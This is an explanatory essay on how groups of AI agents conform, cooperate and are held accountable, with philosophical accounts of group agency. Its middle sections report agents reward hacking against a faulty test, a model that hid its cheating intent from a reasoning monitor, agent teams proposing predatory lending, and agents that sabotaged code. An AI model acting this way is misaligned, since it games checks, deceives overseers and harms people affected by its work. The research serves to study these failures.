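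How much a majority's size matters depends on the model and the set-up. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 percent when the majority against it shrank from six agents to three. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no trend with size among groups of 10 to 40 agents told to fit in. Remedies that work in human groups may not work for models. A single dissenter usually makes it much easier for people to resist a majority, but one dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's conformity from 30.0 to 39.9 percent in one of the tests. Having each agent record its answer before it sees the others' may be safer, just as honeybee scouts inspect a site themselves before they dance for it.

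People often conform because they want to belong. De Marzo's agents conformed even though they had no relationships to preserve and faced no penalty for standing out, so their agreement is poor evidence of a shared identity.

### Agents that call themselves a swarm

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that had started out separately pooled their findings during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It also reports that some agents, often with little of their own budget left, risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. Some agents called the group a "collective" or a "swarm", and people disagree about how much to read into those words.

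On one view, the words helped cause the behaviour. A language model's behaviour depends partly on what its context implies it is. An agent that reads messages addressed to a swarm may start writing such messages itself, which other agents then read. The word "swarm" also has strong associations, both with ants and birds that solve problems together and with locusts that strip a field. Agents that act in keeping with these associations might become more willing to make sacrifices for the group, or more destructive.

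Others think the agents were trading favours. Training mostly rewards an agent for completing its own task, so it may help others because they might help it later, or because a discovery that works for all of them also works for it. "Swarm" would then be only a convenient name for the other agents. METR's findings fit both views to some extent. The agents expected the group's research to be broadly useful, which is compatible with self-interest, but they also had the general inclination to help "peers" that Wu and colleagues quote. An agent with little budget left gives up little by taking a risk for the group, but it also has little time to get help in return.

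To separate these explanations, researchers could give two sets of agents the same tasks, means of communication and prospect of reward, but address only one set as a "swarm". If agents in both sets helped their fellow members equally, the word would make no difference. If the "swarm" agents helped more, even at the end of a run when nobody could return the favour, that would suggest they were treating the group's success as their own. Such a test is reasonable under Gold and Sugden's definition, which concerns how an agent chooses and does not require a feeling of belonging.

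There is strong evidence that running on the same model makes agents behave alike, and Riedl's experiment shows that personas can change how agents coordinate. The evidence that agents identify with a group is only suggestive, because it consists largely of what they wrote and of help they gave that might have served their own interests.

If agents do come to identify with a group, the effects will depend largely on which group it is. A reviewer agent that saw itself as part of the clinic might try harder to protect patients. One that saw itself as part of a group of AI agents might be more forgiving of the planner's mistakes, just as Tajfel's schoolboys favoured strangers who supposedly liked the same painter.

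## What moral accountability does and what can replace it

A human reviewer tempted to go easy on a colleague knows she may have to explain herself if a patient is harmed. This can make her read more carefully and keep her from leaving the work to others. Psychologists have studied how accountability affects judgment, and economists have studied how the threat of punishment keeps group members contributing.

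### Having to justify a judgment

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) defines accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under what rules and with what consequences. These details matter because accountability can make judgment better or worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on which kinds improve judgment and which worsen it. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

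When people have to justify their views to an audience, the easiest course is to agree with it, if they know what it thinks. If they don't, they have to anticipate objections, which makes them more critical of their own reasoning. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people's probability estimates more realistic and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments, it made people defensive, more willing to put further money into a failing project, or more easily distracted by irrelevant details.

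The effects of accountability also depend on whether people answer for their methods or their results. Checks on methods can become a ritual that impresses superiors but improves nothing. Checks on results can reward luck, and people find ways around them. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, at a cost to the company.

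An operator can recreate some of the helpful conditions whether or not an agent feels answerable to anyone. If the clinic's planner doesn't reveal which dose it expects, the worker cannot simply agree with it. A reviewer agent that starts with an empty context has no earlier judgment to defend. These measures remove two known sources of bias, but the human experiments cannot show whether they make an agent more self-critical.

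### Paying to punish free riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play the four-player public goods game described earlier, with the same payoffs and 20 new tokens each round. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each player had contributed and could then assign one another penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The first point against a player cost the punisher one token, and further points became more expensive.

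When the same four people stayed together, the average contribution in the last round was 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. When the groups changed every round, the averages were 1.9 and 12.3. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, which suggests that the threat alone had an effect. Players who contributed far less than the others received the most punishment points.

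A little punishment is enough to make free riding unprofitable. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44 tokens instead of 32. If each of the others assigns her one point, she loses 13.2 tokens and keeps 30.8, so she would have done better to contribute. But assigning a point costs a token, so each of the three would prefer to let the other two punish her. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma, because enforcing cooperation is itself a contribution that players can leave to others.

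Fehr and Gächter's students punished free riders even when they were very unlikely to meet the same people again, which the paper attributes to anger. Moral accountability motivates the punishment here, since people who think free riding is wrong will pay to punish it. But the free riders may have contributed more only because they were losing money.

Small language models do not reproduce this pattern. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the same game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family from 2024. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the six models tended to punish players who contributed more, although the largest punished those who contributed less. Newer models may choose their targets better, but an operator doesn't have to rely on them. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested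 Agent Societies* (2026) adapts a design in which one program monitors a market and another imposes escalating penalties. The second program can impose penalties without anger or a willingness to pay, so the second-order dilemma disappears.

### Reviewers, validators, logs and reputation

Automatic penalties are one of several substitutes for moral accountability. Another is a validator, an ordinary program that tests work against a fixed rule. The clinic's validator could reject any children's dose that lacks the words "per kilogram". This keeps some errors out of the finished sheet even if the worker never learns of them, but it changes the worker's behaviour only if the worker gets the rejected draft back and can try again.

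A reviewer agent can judge matters that no simple rule covers, such as whether a warning is misleading. But unlike a validator, it is open to influence. Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, set up a group of agents to process a patient's case. One agent recommended the treatment in the clinical guidelines, and another, whose instructions presented it as a senior clinician, recommended a different one. The auditor agent deferred to the senior clinician, whose plan became the group's final answer in all ten runs. Removing job titles from the work before the auditor reads it might help.

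A log of what each agent read, wrote and did lets an operator find the step that went wrong and correct the instructions or tools involved. The log prevents nothing by itself, though it may affect how agents behave if they know someone will read it.

Reputation influences how much others rely on an agent. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any of them might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. A program could track these contradictions and report them to a weaker model. The other agents could then stop relying on the liar even if it felt no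 shame and didn't know it had a bad reputation.

### Penalties for an agent that can be copied

A penalty is different because it is supposed to change the offender's own choices. Suppose an agent gains G by breaking a rule, gets caught with probability q and then loses D. If it cares only about these amounts, the penalty deters it when

qD > G

With a gain of 5, a 50 percent chance of getting caught and a penalty of 20, the expected loss is 10, so the agent should obey. But operators can copy agents at will. If a new copy with a clean record costs k, the operator can abandon the old one whenever the penalty is larger than that. The condition becomes

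q × min(D, k) > G

If a new copy costs 2, the expected loss falls to 1 and the penalty no longer deters, whatever its nominal size. A reputation is equally easy to escape unless it is attached to something expensive to replace, such as the operator's own account.

The formula also assumes that the agent is trying to avoid the loss. Some agents respond to deductions they know about in advance, as Claude Fable 5 did in Malenfant's experiment. But a penalty imposed after a task ends has no effect on the next copy, which starts without any memory of it, unless someone writes it into that copy's context. Vague warnings may not help either. Huang and colleagues found that agents warned against collusion kept looking for ways to exploit a system as long as it did nothing to enforce the warnings.

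Developers can instead apply the penalty during training, which changes the model and therefore every later copy. This can work even if no agent ever fears a penalty, but it can also teach a model to hide its cheating rather than stop. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they penalised the model in training for what the monitor found, the model kept cheating under strong training pressure and wrote reasoning that hid its intent. People who fear punishment also hide things, but some would feel bound by the rule even if they were sure they wouldn't be caught.

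### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Vaid's own experiments concern reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. Under the rules, agents were not allowed to tailor their code to the tests and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

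Seven percent of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code. A program marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then planted records that differed in a single respect. One accepted cheat raised the share of cheating agents from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 44 to 96 percent for Luna. Luna's high starting rate came largely from a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated without having seen another agent do so. Their instructions still explicitly prohibited cheating, but many agents apparently took the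 description of the check as permission.

Rejecting cheats did little to deter other agents from cheating. In one experiment, a reviewer agent read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat in the record (about 34 percent) cheated too. One likely reason is that agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Vaid suggests deleting rejected cheats from the record, but has not yet tested this.

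In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat had received a penalty. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. The agents reading the line had not received a penalty themselves, so the line may have worked by correcting their idea of what the system allowed. Because it mentioned both the reversal and the penalty, the experiment cannot show which mattered.

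Objections from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and none of the code was labelled. A single planted cheater led 30 percent of agents to cheat within a few rounds. Warnings from honest agents reduced that share to 12 percent.

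Agents are easy to reset, which weakens penalties, but here resetting also removed most of the influence of seeing an accepted cheat. Of the agents that had seen one, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, although the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32 percent among agents whose first record had also been empty, and 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat.

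Most of these experiments used only Luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

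### Facts spread over four agents

A group can also fail because honest members don't press what they know. Anthropic's four-agent test, mentioned earlier, uses what psychologists call a hidden profile. The agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then vote for one. The facts they all have favour the wrong option, but each agent also has facts of its own that should decide the vote for the right one.

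Only the groups running on Mythos 5 did better than a coin toss, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Human groups fail in the same way, even though their members are accountable to one another. Accountability could help, because people who expect blame for withholding a decisive fact have a reason to mention it. It could also make the problem worse, because, as Tetlock's research suggests, people who must justify themselves to colleagues whose opinion they already know have a reason to agree with them.

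Changing the procedure may therefore help more than assigning blame. An operator could have each agent list all its facts before anyone states a preference, then give the combined list to a single agent to decide. The fully informed agent scored nearly perfectly, which suggests that this would work if the lists were complete. Anthropic did not test it, and it would be harder in practice, where an agent may have thousands of facts and not know which ones the others lack.

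### Moral caution in divided work

Splitting work into roles can also make a group less careful about harm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks where a harmful solution would serve the business goal. In ten tasks, a consultancy of agents had to write a business proposal. Each of these tasks was based on conduct for which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In the other two, a team of agents had to write software, one program for recommending news articles and one for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis. Shen and colleagues measured the proposals' ethics by how well they followed principles from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

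In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health. A group of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the group scored 0.8 and 0.35.

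Single agents refused more often than groups did, which raised their ethics scores, but refusals accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing how they had been produced also judged the groups' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the agents' messages. First, a manager agent split the task into narrow parts, and ethical limits it left out of those parts tended to be lost. For example, an agent that only had to project revenue did not consider who would pay. Second, when other agents emailed their concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. In the news task, a reviewer that had developed a more balanced method still approved one that maximised misinformation.

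In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less when they think someone else will act. Shen and colleagues suggest that the presence of reviewers may have had this effect on the agents. This explanation fits the reviewer in the news task, but the agent projecting revenue may never have noticed a problem, just as most of Wu and colleagues' agents failed to notice work that was nobody's job. Agents that don't see the harm need to know the purpose of the whole task, while agents that see it but leave it to others need to be clearly assigned to deal with it.

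Dividing the work does not always have this effect. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news task. The two GPT models showed little or no gap in most scenarios, partly because GPT-4.1 also scored poorly alone. All these models are at least a year old. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that better training can solve much of the problem, but developers who test only single agents won't know whether it has.

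### Whether functional accountability is enough

The argument for relying on functional accountability alone is that a group's results depend on what its members do, regardless of how they feel about it. When 1,000 agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a program could check every step, so it made no difference whether any agent felt answerable for mistakes. Checks can also avoid some faults of human accountability. A validator does not become defensive, and an operator can replace a reviewer that has grown attached to its earlier decisions.

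Critics can reply that a check covers only what its designer thought of. In Vaid's experiments the check was wrong, and the agents that satisfied it had broken the rules. A second check might catch the fault, but it could also be faulty. Someone has to notice when a rule no longer serves its purpose, and people who feel answerable to those affected have a reason to watch for this.

But they often don't look. Heinz's managers and the people in the companies behind Shen and colleagues' scenarios were all morally accountable. Functional accountability therefore seems enough for reliable performance when a dependable check covers everything that matters, as it nearly does in mathematics. A dosing sheet is a harder case because it can pass every item on a good checklist and still mislead a tired nurse.

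Moral accountability matters more when the goal itself is bad. A loan officer who would be ashamed to exploit poor customers may refuse to do it, even if every check in the bank measures profit. Some agents behave similarly, as the single Opus 4.1 agent did. But an objection achieves little if the rest of the group can ignore it. Vaid describes a study in which agents reported a cheat to their collective but could not stop it from spreading. An operator could make objections effective by letting any agent halt the work and refer it to a human, but some agent would still have to see a reason to object.

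People who hold themselves accountable also repair harm without being told to. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, some of the agents that apologised for sabotage also removed their malicious code. Removing the code was useful regardless of what the apologies meant.

Operators can automate repairs for the kinds of damage they foresee, for instance by restoring deleted files. People discover other harms only after the agents have finished. If a patient falls ill because of the dosing sheet, the four agents that wrote it will have stopped running long before. The pharmacist who signed it can call everyone else who received the drug, and she may do so without being asked.

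## When a group counts as an agent in its own right

Checks, contracts and assigned goals can replace the social supports only where those supports cause good performance. Some philosophers hold that people who lack certain attitudes towards one another are not acting together, however well their separate actions combine. On that view, a group of AI agents could write a perfect dosing sheet without doing anything jointly. Other philosophers ask whether a group is itself an agent, with beliefs and goals, and their conditions for group agency depend much less on what the members think of one another.

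### Searle's we-intentions

John Searle imagines people sitting in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet. An onlooker might see no difference, but only the dancers are doing something together. In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, Searle (2010) holds that the dancers have intentions of the form "we are doing this", which are not reducible to intentions of the form "I am doing this".

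These we-intentions exist in individual minds, and Searle rules out any group mind. A person can have one even when there is no group. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, someone who stops to help with a stalled car can intend that "we" push it, even if the supposed partner is only stretching his calves before a run.

To show that ordinary intentions are not enough for cooperation, Searle describes business school graduates who have all read Adam Smith. Each sets out to get rich, believing that everyone's selfishness will benefit humanity and that the others believe this too. Each intends to do her part in helping humanity, but they are not cooperating.

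On Searle's account, each member of a group needs a mind that can have intentions. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, shares Searle's view that a state is mental only if it is conscious or can give rise to a conscious state. If that is right, AI agents can have we-intentions only if they can be conscious. Searle denied that running a program is enough even for understanding.

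The case for we-intentions in AI agents is weak even without that principle. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them. It discusses a theory that a model's words refer to things because the model maps its internal states onto the world. Even if that theory is right, the model could use words without intending anything, so an agent that writes "we" need not have a we-intention.

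### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert explains acting together by what people owe one another. In her example, Queenie and Rom are walking to town to shop. When Queenie slows down, Rom tells her to hurry, and she apologizes. When she later says she is going no further, Rom thinks she can't just decide that.

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, attributes Rom's reaction to a joint commitment. Two people form one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other and both know this. They must then act, as far as possible, as a single body with their shared intention would. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to demand that the other keep it and to rebuke the other for breaking it. Gilbert holds that these obligations differ from moral ones because they exist even if the shared aim is wicked or one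 person forced the other to agree.

On Gilbert's account, people can share an intention even if none of them wants the result. For example, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, but on the way each decides to stop halfway. Before either has told the other, a passer-by asks how far they are going, and Olive says that they intend to reach the top. Gilbert thinks her answer is true. Michael Bratman disagrees, and in a reply quoted in *Intuitions about joint commitment* he holds that the shared intention ended when Ned changed his mind.

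AI agents can easily perform the outward steps of offering to take on a task, accepting another agent's offer and complaining when that agent breaks its word. An engineer could also stop an agent from dropping a task until its partner releases it. But that rule would work even if neither agent owed the other anything, whereas Gilbert requires the members of a group to understand that they have obligations to each other. Her account therefore requires something close to moral accountability, and agents that apologise for sabotage do not clearly meet that requirement.

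### Bratman's interlocking plans

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) tries to explain acting together without a new kind of intention or a special kind of obligation. Two friends are walking down Fifth Avenue with a stranger beside them at the same speed. All three avoid bumping into one another, and each knows what the others are doing. Bratman argues that the friends differ from the stranger in how their plans connect.

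Suppose two people are going to New York together. Bratman's conditions are that

- each intends that they both go;
- each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out bundling the other into a car;
- each intends that their detailed plans fit together, which rules out tricking a partner who wants to drive into taking the train;
- each is disposed to help the other if necessary;
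- each will keep the intention only as long as the other does;
- each responds to what the other intends and does along the way;
- all of this is common knowledge between them.

Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient and allows that other arrangements might also count. He agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to one another, but denies that acting together requires them. Two singers can perform a duet after telling each other that either may stop whenever she likes. Gilbert replies that the singers have merely agreed to proceed as if they had no obligations.

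Of the three accounts, Bratman's is the easiest for AI agents to satisfy. He identifies intentions by what they lead an agent to do, which is to look for means, reject conflicting options and resist reconsidering without good reason. An agent that keeps a plan and adjusts it to fit its partners' plans does much of this. Some models plausibly have the disposition to help too, since most of Wu and colleagues' agents acted once they noticed a need. The clinic's two workers still don't satisfy his account, because neither knows that the other exists.

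Agents can also produce a joint result without meeting these conditions. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents pursued their own tasks and had access to a store that nobody had told them was shared. They reached joint success only by using what other agents had left there. In runs where a list showed an agent an entry written by another, an agent then read such an entry in 213 of 215 such runs in one version of the experiment and 280 of 286 in a second. A routine workflow instruction made a large difference. Without it, three quarters of the agents running on GPT-6 Astra never saved their own intermediate result after finding the store empty. The experiment did not establish that any agent intended to coordinate, so these agents may resemble Searle's runners more than his dancers.

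Earlier AI researchers avoided this uncertainty by designing agents for teamwork. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe models of collaboration that require all participants to share an overarching goal and that represent what each believes and plans. This work suggested that developers had to build the abilities needed for teamwork into agents from the start. Language models may have acquired some of these abilities from human text, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent has a shared plan or only writes as if it had one.

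### List and Pettit's conditions

A group can act jointly without becoming an agent. Bratman thinks two people walking together are usually not a subject with intentions of its own, because such a subject needs a fairly rich and coherent web of attitudes, and the pair share only a few. A group can also be an agent without its members acting jointly. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a graduate student whose rocket research is funded because the United States wants to win the space race. If the United States is an agent, the student is part of it, but she cares only about her career and her mortgage.

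List's definition of a group agent builds on *Group Agency*, a 2011 book he wrote with Philip Pettit. The definition requires beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on both, but it doesn't specify what beliefs and goals are made of. A company's accounts and strategy could therefore play the same roles as a person's beliefs and desires.

List argues that group agents are real because social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of firms and states without them. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in gravity. The argument doesn't extend to pedestrians on a street, because treating them as one agent doesn't help us understand them, or to workers on strike, because their individual choices explain what happens. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree about its goals, as long as we can't explain what it does without treating it as an agent.

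The clinic's four agents have something that fills each of the three roles. Their drafts represent the facts about the drug. The request and the checklist represent what the sheet should be like, and the agents revise the sheet until it fits. It is less clear that anyone needs to treat the four as one agent, because a person could explain the sheet from their messages. With a thousand agents, a description of the whole group might be the only description a person could use. Critics could object that this reflects the observer's limits and reveals little about the group.

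### The discursive dilemma

If a group's judgments always matched those of most members, we would have little reason to attribute them to the group itself. But to stay consistent, a group sometimes has to depart from the majority view. Suppose the clinic replaces its one reviewer with three and releases a sheet only if the doses are correct and the warnings are complete.

| | Are the doses correct? | Are the warnings complete? | Release the sheet? |
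|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. If the clinic lets the reviewers vote only on the conclusion, it has no consistent reasons for its decision. If it lets them vote on the premises and derives the conclusion, it releases a sheet that two of the three would have held back. With a third premise, a group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, three colleagues will take a train only if it is safe, quick and scenic. Each thinks it fails on a different point, so the group finds by two votes to one that it meets each requirement, and they board a train that none of them would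 have chosen.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can treat all members alike, decide every proposition by the same method, using only the votes on that proposition, and still guarantee complete and consistent judgments whenever the members' own judgments are consistent. A group that has to act on its judgments must therefore give up one of these requirements. Pettit concludes that a group can have a mind of its own if it derives its conclusions from its premises and holds itself to its past judgments.

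Voting on the premises keeps the group consistent but can make it less cautious. Suppose each reviewer judges each premise correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The group then releases a sound sheet about 80 percent of the time if it votes on the premises and about 70 percent if it votes on the conclusion. It releases a sheet with wrong doses and complete warnings 9.3 percent of the time if it votes on the premises and 6.9 percent if it votes on the conclusion. A clinic that fears bad sheets more than delays might prefer to vote on the conclusion, although this makes the group less like a single reasoner.

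One objection to Pettit is that the members themselves may keep the group consistent. If each colleague wants the group to reason well and accepts the train for that reason, their individual aims explain the decision without a group mind. Among AI agents, a short program could derive the conclusion from the votes, so no reviewer would need such an aim or even know that the others exist. But somebody at the clinic chose the program, and that person's aim might explain the group's consistency.

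### A group that behaves like one goal-seeker

List also applies Dennett's test of successful prediction to groups. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give this idea a mathematical form. They start with a detailed model, in which the members choose separately, and a simpler one, in which a single goal-seeker replaces them. The simpler model is valid if

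outcome of M after change y, translated by τ = outcome of M* after change ω(y)

where M is the detailed model, M* is the simpler one, τ translates outcomes from M to M*, and ω does the same for changes. If outcomes depend on chance, their probabilities have to match. The match must hold for every change that ω covers, because two models can agree about what a group does now and disagree about what it would do if circumstances changed.

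Their main example is the actor-critic method, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions. The actor's score is the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action.

Suppose a robot can turn left or right. It reaches a room with a charger 20 percent of the time if it turns left and 70 percent of the time if it turns right, and otherwise ends up in an empty room. The charger room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the empty room with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts

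left: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

right: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

so the actor turns right. If someone swaps the rewards of the two rooms, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor turns left.

Neither the actor nor the critic pursues the reward. The critic gains nothing from a high reward if it predicted a low one, and the actor would score just as well with a critic that wrongly predicted a reward every time. Yet the pair always takes the action with the higher expected reward, no matter how someone changes the rooms or the rewards. A single agent that maximises reward is therefore an exact model of the pair. The model doesn't cover damage to the critic, because it doesn't include the critic as a separate part.

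Members can thus form a collective agent without a common goal. A common goal is also not enough to make them one, as Jørgensen and colleagues show with two agents in the Hi-Lo game. If each only makes the best reply to the other, the pair can get stuck on Low, whereas a single agent in control of both choices would always pick High. The pair does behave like one agent if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice.

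Whether a group behaves like a single agent also depends on the rules that connect its members. In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues had 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much their countries would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted the results by treating each country as one agent. When each country adopted its median vote, the predictions had 88.6 percent less error than a baseline that assumed nothing would change. Under a system of payments that makes it worthwhile to report preferences honestly, they had 95.0 percent less error. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, they had 9.3 percent more error than the baseline. The citizens were the same in all three cases, so the voting rule determined how closely a country resembled a single agent. The payment system's success is unsurprising, because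 the formula for a country's goals has the same form as the sum of its citizens' goals.

### Whether the test is too easy to pass

Anything passes a behavioural test for agency if the tester is free to choose which goal to attribute to it. A stone, for example, behaves exactly like an agent that values all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, but point out that such a description avoids false predictions only because it predicts nothing informative. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of choosing changes when its circumstances do. A thermostat with a fixed rule does not qualify, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. They also prove that, under certain conditions, members whose rules never adapt cannot form a non-trivial collective agent.

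That makes the test harder, but several goals can still fit the same behaviour. The clinic's four agents might be aiming for safe sheets or only for sheets that pass the checklist, and they would act the same way in both cases as long as the checklist is sound. To tell the two goals apart, the clinic would have to put a mistake in the checklist and see which goal the group follows. Vaid did this for individual agents, using faulty programming tests.

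An operator may also want to show that some agents do not form a collective agent. For example, a reviewer protects patients only if it does not end up working with the planner to get drafts approved. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest their method for similar cases, such as checking that AI agents set to debate each other are not colluding, but they have not yet applied it to groups of language models.

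Critics who tie minds to consciousness reject any behavioural test. Ludwig grants that a conscious mind could in principle arise from a group of individuals, but sees no reason to think this happens. On this view, "the company wants to expand" may be useful for prediction without describing a desire. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining agency as rational, goal-driven behaviour and leaving open whether agency involves anything more.

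### Whether group minds explain anything

The philosopher Robert Rupert raised a different objection in 2005. When a group does something clever, its members' thoughts and the documents they pass around already explain what happened. Adding a mental state of the group gives a second explanation of the same events, and a simpler theory would leave it out. In the clinic, the planner read the request, the workers searched, and the reviewer compared the draft with a list. Saying that the group also believed the dose was correct seems to add nothing to this explanation.

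Bryce Huebner replies in *Macrocognition* (2014) that the same reasoning would eliminate individual minds. A person's brain consists of specialised systems for seeing, remembering and moving, none of which has the person's beliefs. If we can still say that the person believes something, then explaining a whole by its parts does not rule out the whole having beliefs. Rupert's side can answer that the members of a committee have beliefs that explain what the committee does, whereas the parts of a brain have no beliefs. That answer works less well for groups of AI agents. If the agents have no real beliefs, the group's beliefs would not duplicate those of its members, though it would also be more doubtful that the group has any.

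Huebner does not count a group as a mind if its behaviour follows from the plans of a few powerful people or emerges from simple rules. The first restriction probably excludes the clinic's four agents, because they carry out a procedure that the clinic designed. A large group that invented its own division of labour would be a better candidate.

Georg Theiner, writing with Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone in 2010, bases his defence on how a group is organised. If members swap places, the group's total weight stays the same, but its ability to solve problems may change. Couples who have lived together for years often divide up what they remember, and each knows what to ask the other. What they can recall together depends on that arrangement, so a list of what each partner remembers does not fully explain it. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that the group's score rose when they gave the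 most able agents the most connections.

Rupert could accept all of this. A traffic jam also depends on how cars are arranged, and nobody thinks a traffic jam has a mind. Theiner makes a stronger case that groups have abilities of their own than that they have beliefs or desires. To predict and control a group of AI agents, we may only need to know its abilities.

### What each account requires

In the table below, "helpful" means that a group can do without the support but may work better with it. Members who intend to pursue a joint activity count as having a shared motivation even if their reasons differ, as when rival parties pass a law together. Members of Gilbert's groups share an identity only in the sense that they must see themselves as bound to act as one body. List and Pettit's group agents can exist without any of the supports, but in practice they often rely on members who act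 jointly. Votes and averages don't need the supports either, though members may judge more carefully if they care about the answer or expect to justify it.

| Form of collective intelligence and account | Shared motivation | Shared identity | Moral accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled judgment (votes and averages) | Helpful | Unnecessary | Helpful |
| Joint action (Searle) | Required | Required | Unnecessary |
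| Joint action (Gilbert) | Unnecessary | Required | Required, though the obligations need not be moral |
| Joint action (Bratman) | Required | Unnecessary | Helpful |
| Group agency (List and Pettit) | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Group agency (Jørgensen and colleagues) | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |

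## How an outcome can leave no one responsible

A group of agents can harm someone even if the group doesn't count as an agent itself. In that case, only its members or the people who built and used it can be blamed, and none of them may deserve it.

### The conditions for blame

By List's conditions, a person deserves blame for a harm only if she has control, access to the relevant information, and the ability to be guided by moral judgements. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees give examples of people who are not to blame. A sleepwalker is not responsible for the mess he makes, because he cannot plan or tell right from wrong while asleep. A bank teller is not responsible for a robbery that she could have stopped only by risking her life.

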